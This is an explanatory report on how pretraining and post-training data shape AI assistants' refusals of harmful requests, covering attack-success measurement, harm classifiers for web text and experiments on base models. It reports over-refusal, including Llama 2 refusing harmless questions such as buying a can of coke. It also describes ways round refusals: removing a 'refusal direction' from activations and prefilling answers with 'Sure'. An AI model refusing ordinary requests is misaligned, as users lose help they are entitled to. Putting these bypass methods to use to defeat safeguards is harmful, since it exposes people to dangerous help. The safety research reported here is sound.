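# How training data shapes the way AI assistants handle harmful requests

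## How assistants are trained and how their answers to harmful requests are measured

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that predicts what text comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the public web. The web contains crime reporting, court records, crime fiction, hate speech and some working instructions for illegal acts, and many people suspect that training on this material makes a model more likely to help with harmful requests. Testing this takes care because training has several stages, each with its own kind of text, and because "more likely to help" can mean several things.

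### From web pages to an assistant

Most leading developers disclose little about their training data. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly all of its own, which makes its Olmo 3 models a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the text used at every stage of training.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76% of them, academic PDFs 14%, computer code 7%, and mathematical pages and papers most of the rest; Wikipedia made up 0.04%. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. It removed pages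 on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, non-English text, and pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then used a quality classifier to determine which pages to repeat several times and which to leave out. These filters sort by source, language, form and quality, so a newspaper's account of a fraud trial would pass all of them.

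Midtraining uses the same prediction task as pretraining but different text. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens. About a fifth was mathematics, a fifth was code, 27% was carefully chosen web pages, and much of the remainder was question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning written by other AI models. Some 1.1 billion tokens came from Tülu 3, an earlier public collection of example answers. The team later took its safety prompts for fine-tuning from Tülu 3 as well, so the midtraining text probably included some written refusals. The model produced by these stages is called the base model. Recent base models may have had some exposure to safety training, although people often describe them as having had none.

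Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and for the "Instruct" version of Olmo 3 it had three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers to prompts. The Olmo 3 team used 2.15 million prompts, of which about 110,000, or 5%, came from three safety collections. In preference training, each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. This step used 260,000 prompts, about a tenth of them from the same safety collections. For many pairs, the team used a large model's answer as the better one and a very small model's answer as the worse one, without comparing them. In reinforcement learning, the last step, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average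 more likely. The 172,000 prompts for this step covered mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no separate safety set.

The proportions vary between developers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in midtraining and 37.5 billion in post-training. Post-training was about 0.3% of the total.

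A third of one percent of the training data can still have a large effect. Olmo 3 also comes in a "Think" version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. At 7 billion parameters (weights), the finished Think model has a safety score of 70.7 and the finished Instruct model 87.6, where higher is better. The two models share a base, and therefore the same pretraining, so the 17-point gap must come from later training, or from the habit of reasoning at length that later training instilled.

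### Counting harmful answers

Harmful compliance means giving real help with a request that the model should decline under a safety policy. Refusal means declining such a request, with or without an explanation or a safer alternative. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

Some answers both refuse and comply. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) classifies these as partial refusals. One such answer called killing time at an airport harmful, then suggested ways to pass the time there. Other answers were full refusals. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 mistook the drink for the drug and declined to help. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's words), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions in the test and partly refused another 22%. These figures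 are for a 2023 model, but testing on harmless questions is still necessary because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests.

The usual measure for harmful requests is the attack success rate, or ASR. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise or pad a harmful request to get it past a model's refusals, though researchers also report an ASR for plain requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as the share of test prompts that draw the harmful behaviour out of the model:

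ASR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

N is the number of prompts, and each c is 1 if a judge finds that the answer carries out the harmful request and 0 if not. If a model answers 100 harmful requests and the judge marks 10 of the answers as harmful, the ASR is 10%. A lower ASR means the model is safer.

The difficult part is measuring c. Human labelling is slow, so most studies use an automatic judge, either a list of typical refusal phrases (an answer that contains none of them counts as harmful) or a second language model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. The phrase list agreed with the experts 56% of the time. The best judge, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, agreed 90.7% of the time, but its errors can still distort a score. It wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless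 answers and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. Suppose that 10 of the 100 answers from the model above are harmful. The judge would catch about 9 of those and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 90, giving an ASR near 20%, double the true rate. A model with no harmful answers would score about 12%. Judge error therefore makes up a larger share of each score when the models being compared are safer.

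Those error rates come from one set of answers and will differ for others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,442 human-verified samples, found that standard automatic judges significantly overestimate the success of attacks. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak with an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model may write could change the ASR by up to 30% under phrase matching, and they fixed it at 512. Comparing ASRs from different studies is therefore unreliable. Comparisons within one study, with one judge and one set of prompts, are more reliable, but the results for the two Claude models show that these can fail too.

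Four sets of prompts recur throughout this research.

| Test | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 harmful prompts | Harmful compliance |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving an image | Harmful compliance, mostly under jailbreaks |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless request on the same topic | Harmful compliance and over-refusal |
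| XSTest (2023) | 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, 200 harmful contrasts | Over-refusal |

The four tests are not fully independent. JailbreakBench took 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. AdvBench is also narrow. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts only five types of crime in it and more than 20 questions about bombs, some nearly identical. LJ-Bench's own 630 questions cover 76 types of crime drawn from Californian law and the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states. These include offences against animals and the environment, which the older tests leave out. Training text about poaching could therefore change a model's answers about poaching without changing its AdvBench score.

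### Testing a model that only continues text

These tests are designed for models that answer questions, but a base model continues documents. Given only the line "How do I pick a lock?", it may write another forum question or a paragraph about being stuck outside in the rain, neither of which is compliance or refusal. Testers therefore write the request as the opening of a document that the answer would complete, such as the title "How to pick a lock" followed by "Step 1". In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built evaluations that score completions instead of chat replies, so that developers can track a model's safety during pretraining.

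Prompt format affects both training and measurement. When Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning directly on their base model, simple prompts did far better than the chat templates of finished assistants, because the earlier training text contained few of the special markers those templates use. Format also affects how to interpret a base model's ASR. A document that has reached "Step 1" already contains the start of a compliant answer, so a high score shows that the model can continue the instructions but is weaker evidence of what it would do if a user simply asked. Base models do sometimes decline, but only if the prompt allows for a refusal.

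### Three claims in one

The suspicion about harmful training text combines three claims. Pretraining text may supply the knowledge that makes an answer dangerous. It may affect tone, leading the model to write with the contempt or aggression of its sources. It may also determine how willing the model is to help with a harmful request.

A model's knowledge of a harmful subject, its tone and its willingness to help can vary separately. For example, one JailbreakBench request asks for a business model for a fake charity that uses donations for personal gain. A model whose training included hundreds of court records on charity fraud could explain how the schemes ran and how investigators uncovered them. It might accurately and soberly answer the matching harmless request, about businesses that illegally used charitable donations, but decline to write the plan. A second model might sneer at donors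 as fools who deserve to lose their money, but also decline and offer nothing a fraudster could use. A third might politely agree to help but know too little to produce a usable plan.

Researchers measure knowledge with factual questions, tone with toxicity scores and willingness with refusal rates. The ASR combines knowledge and willingness, because a model needs both to give real help. Removing text from pretraining can therefore lower the ASR by making a model less knowledgeable, even if it is just as willing to help. The ASR also depends heavily on how strict the judge is. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate. By that standard, the model with the useless charity plan complied fully, but a judge that requires a workable plan would give it a zero.

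Maini and colleagues argue that unsafe information is very hard to remove from a model that has learned it. In their words, "alignment is *not* unlearning". If they are right, a model that refuses harmful requests after post-training usually still has the knowledge, and a low attack success rate (ASR) is no evidence that the model learned nothing dangerous from its pretraining text.

### Which documents mattered, and what changes without them

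Researchers have two ways of tracing a model's answer to its training data. Training data attribution starts from a finished model and estimates how much each training document contributed to a given behaviour. Its best-known tool, the influence function, uses gradients to estimate how the model's output would change if one document had slightly more or less weight in training. Data ablation means retraining the model with some documents removed or changed, then comparing the two models.

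Suppose an attribution method ranks fifty court reports as the top contributors to an answer about charity fraud. A model retrained without them might still give the same answer, because thousands of other pages may contain the same facts. Conversely, ten thousand pages with negligible scores may together determine whether the model gives that answer. An estimate of the effect of slightly changing a document's weight in training may also fail when a whole category of text is removed, since every later step of training would then start from a different model.

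How closely training examples resemble a request is also an unreliable guide to their effect on the model's answer. Ettinger and colleagues increased the share of coding prompts in their preference data, and the model's coding scores fell. Emergent misalignment, in which broadly harmful behaviour appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, is more worrying because the examples responsible may look nothing like the requests that reveal the harmful behaviour.

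Only retraining can establish whether the documents caused the behavior, because it produces a model that never saw them. Removing text also shrinks the training set and changes the balance of what remains, so for a fair comparison, the retrained model should see the same amount of text, with neutral material replacing the removed documents. The Olmo team did something similar in short trial runs for midtraining. It trained one copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset plus 5 billion of ordinary web text, trained a second copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, and attributed the difference between them to the candidate dataset.

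Hardly any researchers can afford to retrain a large model for each kind of text they suspect of affecting its behaviour. Building the base model for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 specialised processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole run, including post-training, at $2.75 million. Ablations therefore tend to use short runs or small models, such as the 1.7-billion-parameter model that Maini and colleagues trained, and the results may not carry over to the far larger models behind commercial assistants.

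## Crime-related and other harmful text in web training data

An experiment that removes crime-related text from pretraining needs a rule for which pages count as crime-related. That rule is hard to write because the pages share little beyond their subject. They include news reports, court judgments, detective novels, advice for victims, forum arguments and a smaller number of instructions that someone could follow.

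What a model learns to predict after a mention of crime depends on the type of page. Only a page of instructions reliably goes on to explain how to commit the crime. In a news report, a description of a fraud usually leads to an arrest or a trial, and in a court judgment it leads to findings and a sentence. A page for victims describes the fraud, then lists the warning signs and whom to call. A novel may spend a whole chapter on the planning of a burglary and get the technical details wrong. On a forum, someone who asks how to pass a forged cheque may get a method, a joke or a warning about prison.

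These pages could therefore push a model in opposite directions. Nearly all of them add knowledge, and a long fraud judgment may explain a scheme better than a careless how-to guide. Their tone ranges from a judge's dry prose to abuse on forums. Instructions are examples of giving help, whereas advice pages and forum warnings are examples of people discouraging a crime or declining to assist. Deleting everything about crime would remove both kinds of example. The resulting model might know less but also have been trained on fewer objections, and the net effect on its attack success rate is hard to predict.

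### Pages that discuss harm and pages that promote it

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages by purpose. A "topical" page discusses something harmful in a neutral or educational way, a "toxic" page promotes it or helps people do it, and all other pages are "safe". Each page gets a separate label for each of five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation and radicalisation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For illegal activities, the paper's example of a topical page is IBM's explanation of ethical hacking, and its example of a toxic page is a guide to buying drugs on the dark web.

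To measure how common these pages are, the team wrote a detailed prompt and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni label a million pages from each of three collections. Common Crawl is a free, lightly filtered archive of web pages. C4, from Google, and FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face, are cleaned-up versions of Common Crawl that many developers have used for pretraining. The table gives the percentage of pages with each label. Some pages have several labels, so a column can add up to more than its total.

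| Category | Common Crawl, topical | Common Crawl, toxic | C4, topical | C4, toxic | FineWeb, topical | FineWeb, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Ideological harm | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Sexual content | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Illegal activities | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
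| Total | 3.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 3.9 |

Cleaning up Common Crawl hardly changed the share of pages that promote illegal activity, which stayed between 0.7% and 0.9%. The share of pages that discuss it rose from 0.6% in the raw crawl to 2.4% in FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues attribute this rise to quality filters, which discard many shopping pages and so leave a higher proportion of pages about news, health and law. A model trained on FineWeb therefore gets nearly three pages discussing illegal activity for each page promoting it, while in the raw crawl the pages promoting it are slightly more common.

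FineWeb's toxic total is only slightly lower than Common Crawl's, and the whole reduction comes from sexual content. The other four toxic categories add up to 2.1% of pages in Common Crawl and 3.4% in FineWeb. Most of that increase is in self-inflicted harm, which includes extreme dieting.

Even 0.9% of the Olmo 3 team's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents would be about 87 million. Not all of these would contain usable instructions, because the toxic label for illegal activities also covers advertising for dark-web markets and the malicious publication of people's private details. Smuggling made up 47% of this group and hacking 33%.

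These shares depend on the accuracy of GPT-4 Omni's labels. Two specialists labelled 491 pages by hand as a check. Against their labels, the prompt had a precision of 0.87 for toxic pages of any kind (87% of the pages it flagged were toxic) and a recall of 0.79 (it found 79% of the toxic pages). For illegal activities both figures were 0.77, but the hand-labelled set contained only 21 toxic pages of that kind, so changing a few labels would shift the figures noticeably. Mistakes also matter more for rare categories. Wrongly flagging one harmless page in 200 would add half a percentage point to a measured share of 0.8%.

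Running a large model over billions of pages is expensive, so Mendu and colleagues trained a small one, HarmFormer, to copy the labels. It has 149 million parameters and takes in up to 1,024 tokens, fewer than most court judgments contain. It labels text as safe, topical or toxic in each of the five categories. Its accuracy can be summarized by the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. For toxic pages, HarmFormer's F1 was 0.85 overall, 0.91 for sexual content, 0.76 for illegal activities and 0.51 for hate and violence, where it missed more than half of the toxic pages.

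HarmFormer's overall score of 0.85 measures agreement with GPT-4 Omni's labels, not human ones, so the classifier may have learned GPT-4 Omni's mistakes. Most of its false positives were pages that merely report a harmful incident, an error that Mendu and colleagues trace partly to the original prompt. Deleting every page that HarmFormer calls toxic would therefore remove some crime journalism, which the topical label is meant to protect. The team has not yet trained a language model on the filtered text, so the effect of filtering on a model is unknown.

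### Sorting pages by subject and by form

A news story and a court judgment on the same robbery are both about crime, but a model may learn different things from them. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents a finer system. Its tool, WebOrganizer, labels each page with one of 24 topics, such as Health or Politics, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article, Q&A Forum or Tutorial, for 576 possible pairings.

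The team drafted the categories from existing web directories, then revised the definitions after reading how Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model sorted sample pages. They then trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to imitate the large model, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. They used the classifier to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

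A web page's format is hard to predict from its topic. Wettig and colleagues put the overlap between the two at about 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (each fully determines the other). When they had an algorithm group pages by the similarity of their text, the groups matched topics fairly well (0.46) but formats poorly (0.13). Searching a corpus for text similar to a crime report will therefore probably return crime pages of every format, including both news and instructions.

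WebOrganizer's Crime & Law topic is a poor guide to how much crime-related text a corpus contains. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the topic definitions, which put law enforcement under Crime & Law but financial crime under Finance & Business, so a page about charity fraud would probably not count. A crime novel would probably be classed as Literature. Court judgments don't clearly fit any of the format categories, since Legal Notices covers terms of service, privacy policies and similar texts. Crime & Law presumably also includes a good deal of legal text unrelated to crime.

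Matlin and colleagues ran the classifiers over 1.1 billion documents from Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The topics with the most documents were Science & Technology, Health, Entertainment, and Finance & Business. Among pairings of topic and format, academic writing on Science & Technology was by far the largest, with 14.4% of the tokens, and creative writing in Literature came third with 2.2%. No pairing that included Crime & Law reached 1.2%.

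Developers can use such labels to decide how much of each type of page to include, and this may change a model's supply of crime text without anyone intending it. Wettig and colleagues looked for the mixture that best prepared a model for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the answer strongly boosted tutorials. For MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, it favoured academic writing and Q&A forums. When they combined the two sets of labels, they set each pairing's share by multiplying:

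share of a pairing = share of the topic × share of the format

Boosting tutorials therefore boosts tutorials on every topic, including Crime & Law, unless the mixture cuts that topic by at least as much or a separate filter removes the harmful tutorials.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a list of web addresses. The developer discards every page from a listed site, such as a known pornography site, without looking at the text. No list can cover the whole web. In their 200-billion-token sample, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 sites with more than a thousand pages each and 14.7 million with fewer.

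A word-list filter discards any page that contains a forbidden term. The best-known example, now mostly of historical interest, is the list of mainly sexual words that Google's researchers used to build C4. In Mendu and colleagues' table, toxic sexual pages are far rarer in C4 than in Common Crawl, while toxic pages about illegal activity are almost as common. This fits the choice of words, since a guide to smuggling or fraud can be written without obscene terms.

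A trained classifier's results depend on what its labelled examples have in common. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) describes two classifiers that pretraining teams use. The one supplied with the original Dolma corpus learned from a public collection of comments rated for toxicity. HateBERT learned from posts in Reddit communities banned for abuse. Both mainly detect hostile language, whereas HarmFormer learned from labels about a page's purpose.

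The most flexible filter is a language-model judge, which is given the page and written instructions on what to remove. Mendu and colleagues used a prompt of this kind with GPT-4 Omni, and Maini and colleagues had a judge score FineWeb pages for safety from 0 to 5. Instructions that work with one model may not work as well with another. Mendu and colleagues' prompt had an F1 of 0.83 with GPT-4 Omni, 0.64 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with the smaller Gemma 2.

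The table compares the filters on two imaginary pages. One is a newspaper report of a trafficking trial that quotes sexually explicit messages, and the other is a politely written guide to buying drugs on the dark web. The outcomes are predictions based on how the filters work, not test results.

| Filter | Trial report | Drug guide |
|---|---|---|
| List of addresses | Keeps it, since newspapers are not on the list | Keeps it unless someone has listed the site |
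| Word list | Removes it because of the quotations | Keeps it |
| Toxicity classifier | May remove it because of the quotations | Probably keeps it, since the tone is friendly |
| HarmFormer | May remove it, as it often mislabels reports | Probably removes it |
| Language-model judge | Probably keeps it, though reports cause errors here too | Probably removes it |

The filters that use the least compute are the worst at telling an account of a crime from instructions for committing one. A word list would delete an account of a crime and its prosecution but keep the instructions.

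### What the filters miss and what they wrongly remove

Stranisci and colleagues tested four pretraining filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or region of origin. Two were word lists, including the C4 list, and two were the Dolma and HateBERT classifiers. The team also ran the same sentences through three guardrails, which are models that screen what users ask a finished assistant and what it answers.

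The filters missed a good deal of text about crime. None flagged an advertisement for cannabis sweets, which two of the three guardrails rated unsafe, but the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart. Of 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters, each guardrail rated between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%. Non-violent illegal acts were the largest category among those that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard rated unsafe, at 24%. The filters' designers were looking for hate, abuse and sexual content, so missing text about crime is not really a malfunction.

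Stranisci and colleagues also report that the filters most often flag text mentioning groups that already face discrimination. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men, and 99.3% for Central Americans.

These percentages can mislead because the comparison included only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If the other three filters almost never flag text about some group, nearly every sentence about that group in the comparison will be there because the word list flagged it. The list's rate for that group will then be close to 100%, even if it rarely flags the group in ordinary text. This probably explains part of the Central American figure, since the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences and HateBERT 0.4%. The three guardrails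 were not used to select the sentences, and all three also flagged transgender people and women more often. However, their results tend to match the C4 list's, so they are not a fully independent check.

The audit therefore gives good reason to suspect bias but does not establish how much more likely a page is to be removed because it mentions a transgender woman. Stranisci and colleagues also cite older evidence for this suspicion, a 2021 study of C4 which found that blocklists of this kind remove non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers.

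Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure is not the filters' general error rate. The students' verdicts matched 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. Sex-work advertising was especially divisive. The students marked 41 sentences for removal because they treated people as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

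Practical information was the most common reason for keeping a sentence, with 76 cases. Another 16 were first-person testimony, which matters particularly for crime. A survivor's account of a sexual assault is likely to contain words on the C4 list, so a filter meant to block pornography would also delete descriptions of how the crime affected the victim.

### What developers report filtering

Developers' descriptions of their filters can sound broader than the filters are. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, 2026) introduces Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. In its summary of the safety work, the company says it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data. Its fuller account lists the removal of duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" material, and sensitive personal information, but does not mention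 fraud, smuggling or other crimes. The company plans to add detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

Quality filters can also remove harmful pages, or useful ones, by accident. Reflection AI tested its quality classifier on a small set of deliberately difficult pages, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. The classifier scored 0.91 at separating good pages from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. FineWeb-Edu, a public classifier that rates educational value, scored 0.52. A developer who relied on a classifier like FineWeb-Edu might remove sober writing about crime along with the junk, without having decided to filter out crime.

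Apart from the blocklist of spam and adult sites, none of the Olmo 3 filters targets harmful content either. Some developers also remove technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, but this is a much narrower category than crime-related text. Judging by these two descriptions, a well-written smuggling guide on a site that wasn't blocklisted would probably have entered the training data of both Beam and Olmo 3.

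## What models do with harmful requests before safety training

When a prompt is laid out as a conversation, many base models refuse a large share of harmful requests, even though they have had no post-training and their pretraining text may include the relevant instructions, such as smuggling guides. The share refused differs widely between models.

### Refusals from base models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, tested three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion and Meta's LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. They gave each one JailbreakBench's harmful requests and compared it with a chat model built on it. The base models already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, refusing on average 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of a set of harmless ones. The chat models refused 90% and 3%.

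Because a base model continues documents, the researchers had to format each request so that a reply would naturally follow. Qwen's base model worked with its chat model's template unchanged. Gemma's mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the researchers altered the template slightly. For LLaMA 1, they labelled the request "USER" and the space for the reply "ASSISTANT". They left out the usual opening line of Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA 1, because it describes a helpful and polite assistant and might have prompted refusals by itself.

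A program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". This misses refusals worded differently, so the true rate may be higher than 48%. The other 52% of answers were not all harmful, since a base model often rambles or repeats the question. Kissane and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can shift these rates considerably, so 48% is a rough figure.

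They then looked at whether base and chat models refuse by the same internal means. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. The team averaged the activations for 32 harmful requests, did the same for 32 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a "refusal direction", which they could add to a model's activations or remove from them. If a is an activation and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then removing it gives

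a′ = a − (a · r) r

Adding the direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals. Directions taken from the chat models also worked in these two base models, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism they already had.

### Did the refusals come from ChatGPT?

Web text collected after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 contains copies of its answers, including refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 might have learned to refuse from these copies. But LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests, even though Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT existed, so copied ChatGPT answers can't fully explain the refusals.

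LLaMA 1's refusals, however, were short and blunt, while Vicuna explained at length why a request was wrong. Adding LLaMA 1's own refusal direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't help. Removing the direction did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests. ChatGPT's answers may therefore have given later base models a more polished style of refusal, and perhaps a simpler mechanism for refusing. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, so the age of its data is not the only possible cause of these differences.

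A follow-up test in the post's comments used Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, an older public text collection. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. With Vicuna's opening line added, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were incompetent. One commenter looked for similar refusals in the Pile and found none. Another suggested that a model learns from ordinary writing how different characters behave, including that a henchman tends to have fewer scruples than an assistant. This is plausible because people in forums and fiction often decline to help with crimes, but nobody in the discussion traced the refusals to such text.

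Developers' choices about pretraining data are another possible source. Commenters pointed out that Google had filtered "unwanted or unsafe utterances" out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Alibaba had included instruction data and text written by Qwen 1.5 models in the pretraining data for Qwen 2, the next version, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5.

Newer base models refuse harmful requests at very different rates, and the date of their training data does not explain why. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public collection. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters refused 48%, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion refused 35% and Mistral 7B refused 16%, although all three came out after ChatGPT. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports refusal rates of 97.5% for a Qwen base model, 47.5% for a Llama and 29.5% for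 a Ministral, and suggests that pretraining now often includes safety filtering or safety examples. Developers can also deliberately make a base model safer during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to pretraining text, which cut a base model's attack success rate from 9.89% to as little as 1.01%.

ChatGPT answers copied into training data therefore probably influence how newer base models refuse, but a model can learn to refuse without them. None of these studies retrained a model without those answers to measure their effect.

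### The first words of an answer

A base model's response to a harmful request also depends on how the answer begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. They gave it XSTest's harmless and harmful prompts, supplied the first word or two of the answer, and had it write the rest, collecting eight answers per prompt for each opening. They used the WildGuard classifier to label whether each answer refused and, separately, whether it was harmful.

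| Opening supplied | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful answers to harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4 | 89.1 | 0.1 |
| A full stop, a blank line, then "Okay" | 81.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| "Okay" on the same line | 38.2 | 9.2 | 42.5 |
| "Sure," after a blank line | 17.7 | 3.6 | 56.5 |

Opening the answer with "Sure" doubled the rate of harmful answers. "I'm sorry" nearly eliminated them but also made the model refuse most harmless requests, including how to kill (stop) a Python process. The harmful label includes answers that only start to comply or that repeat the request, so the last column overstates how much usable help the model gave.

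The two versions of "Okay" differ only in what comes before the word, yet one produced about 200 times as many harmful answers as the other. Olmo 3's midtraining data may explain the difference. It contains many examples of long reasoning written by other AI models, and 83% of these begin with "Okay". When "Okay" followed a blank line, the model tended to write in that style. It reasoned about what the user wanted, and when asked for help with a massacre, it wrote that this was serious and illegal before declining. When "Okay" came on the same line as the label, the answers were much shorter, and some gave instructions immediately.

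To test whether such effects come from documents, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token midtraining mixture and trained the model on it. When they started the model's answers to maths problems with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mixture. Starting answers with "Okay" gave 38.3%. The word "chicken", which has no connection to reasoning, had acquired the effect from the documents around it.

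The evidence on refusals is weaker because the researchers did not run the same experiment on them. They found 1,800 documents in Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining text with a paragraph beginning "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". When an answer opened with "I'm sorry", the model's activations became more similar to those produced by these documents. Similar activations do not prove that the documents caused the refusals. The effects also vary between models. In two Qwen 3 base models, "Sure" and "I'm sorry" had much the same effects as in Olmo 3, but "Okay" after a blank line made refusals of harmful prompts less common. This is consistent with each model learning its cues from its own training data.

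These results make it easier to see how later training could change a model's behaviour without teaching it anything new. The chance that a model refuses a request is a sum over all the ways its answer could begin:

P(refusal) = Σ P(opening) × P(refusal given that opening)

Training can raise the refusal rate by making "I'm sorry" a more likely opening, even if what follows each opening stays the same. Openings typical of refusal and of compliance are both already common in the Olmo 3 base model. On a set of 100 harmful prompts, its three most likely first words or phrases were "I", "Sure" and "I'm". After pretraining, the model could already either refuse or comply, and the first few words of its response strongly influenced which it did.

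### The last text before post-training

The text a model sees at the end of pretraining can affect its refusals much later, even if tests right after fine-tuning show no difference. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model that had been partly trained, on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from one of six sources: general web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, writing about how AI systems should behave, safety text, mathematics, or educational text written by an AI model. The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, along with criticism and corrections of them.

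All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, the copy trained on web pages refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the one trained on safety text refused 88.2%, averaged over three tests. After preference training on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for general helpfulness, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy but by only 24.0 in the safety copy. The gap was widest on XSTest's harmful prompts, where the rate fell by 51.9 points in the web copy and 35.7 in the safety copy.

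Reinforcement learning on arithmetic had a similar effect, although neither kind of training was meant to reduce refusals. Both copies learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

Simple imitation of refusals does not explain the difference. The writing about how AI systems should behave contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, yet it gave little consistent protection. The AI-written educational text helped on some tests, and by the end the copy trained on it had an overall refusal rate not significantly different from the safety copy's, so something besides safety content may contribute. Lu and colleagues also checked whether preference training had changed the safety copy less, but it had changed the weights of both copies by about the same amount.

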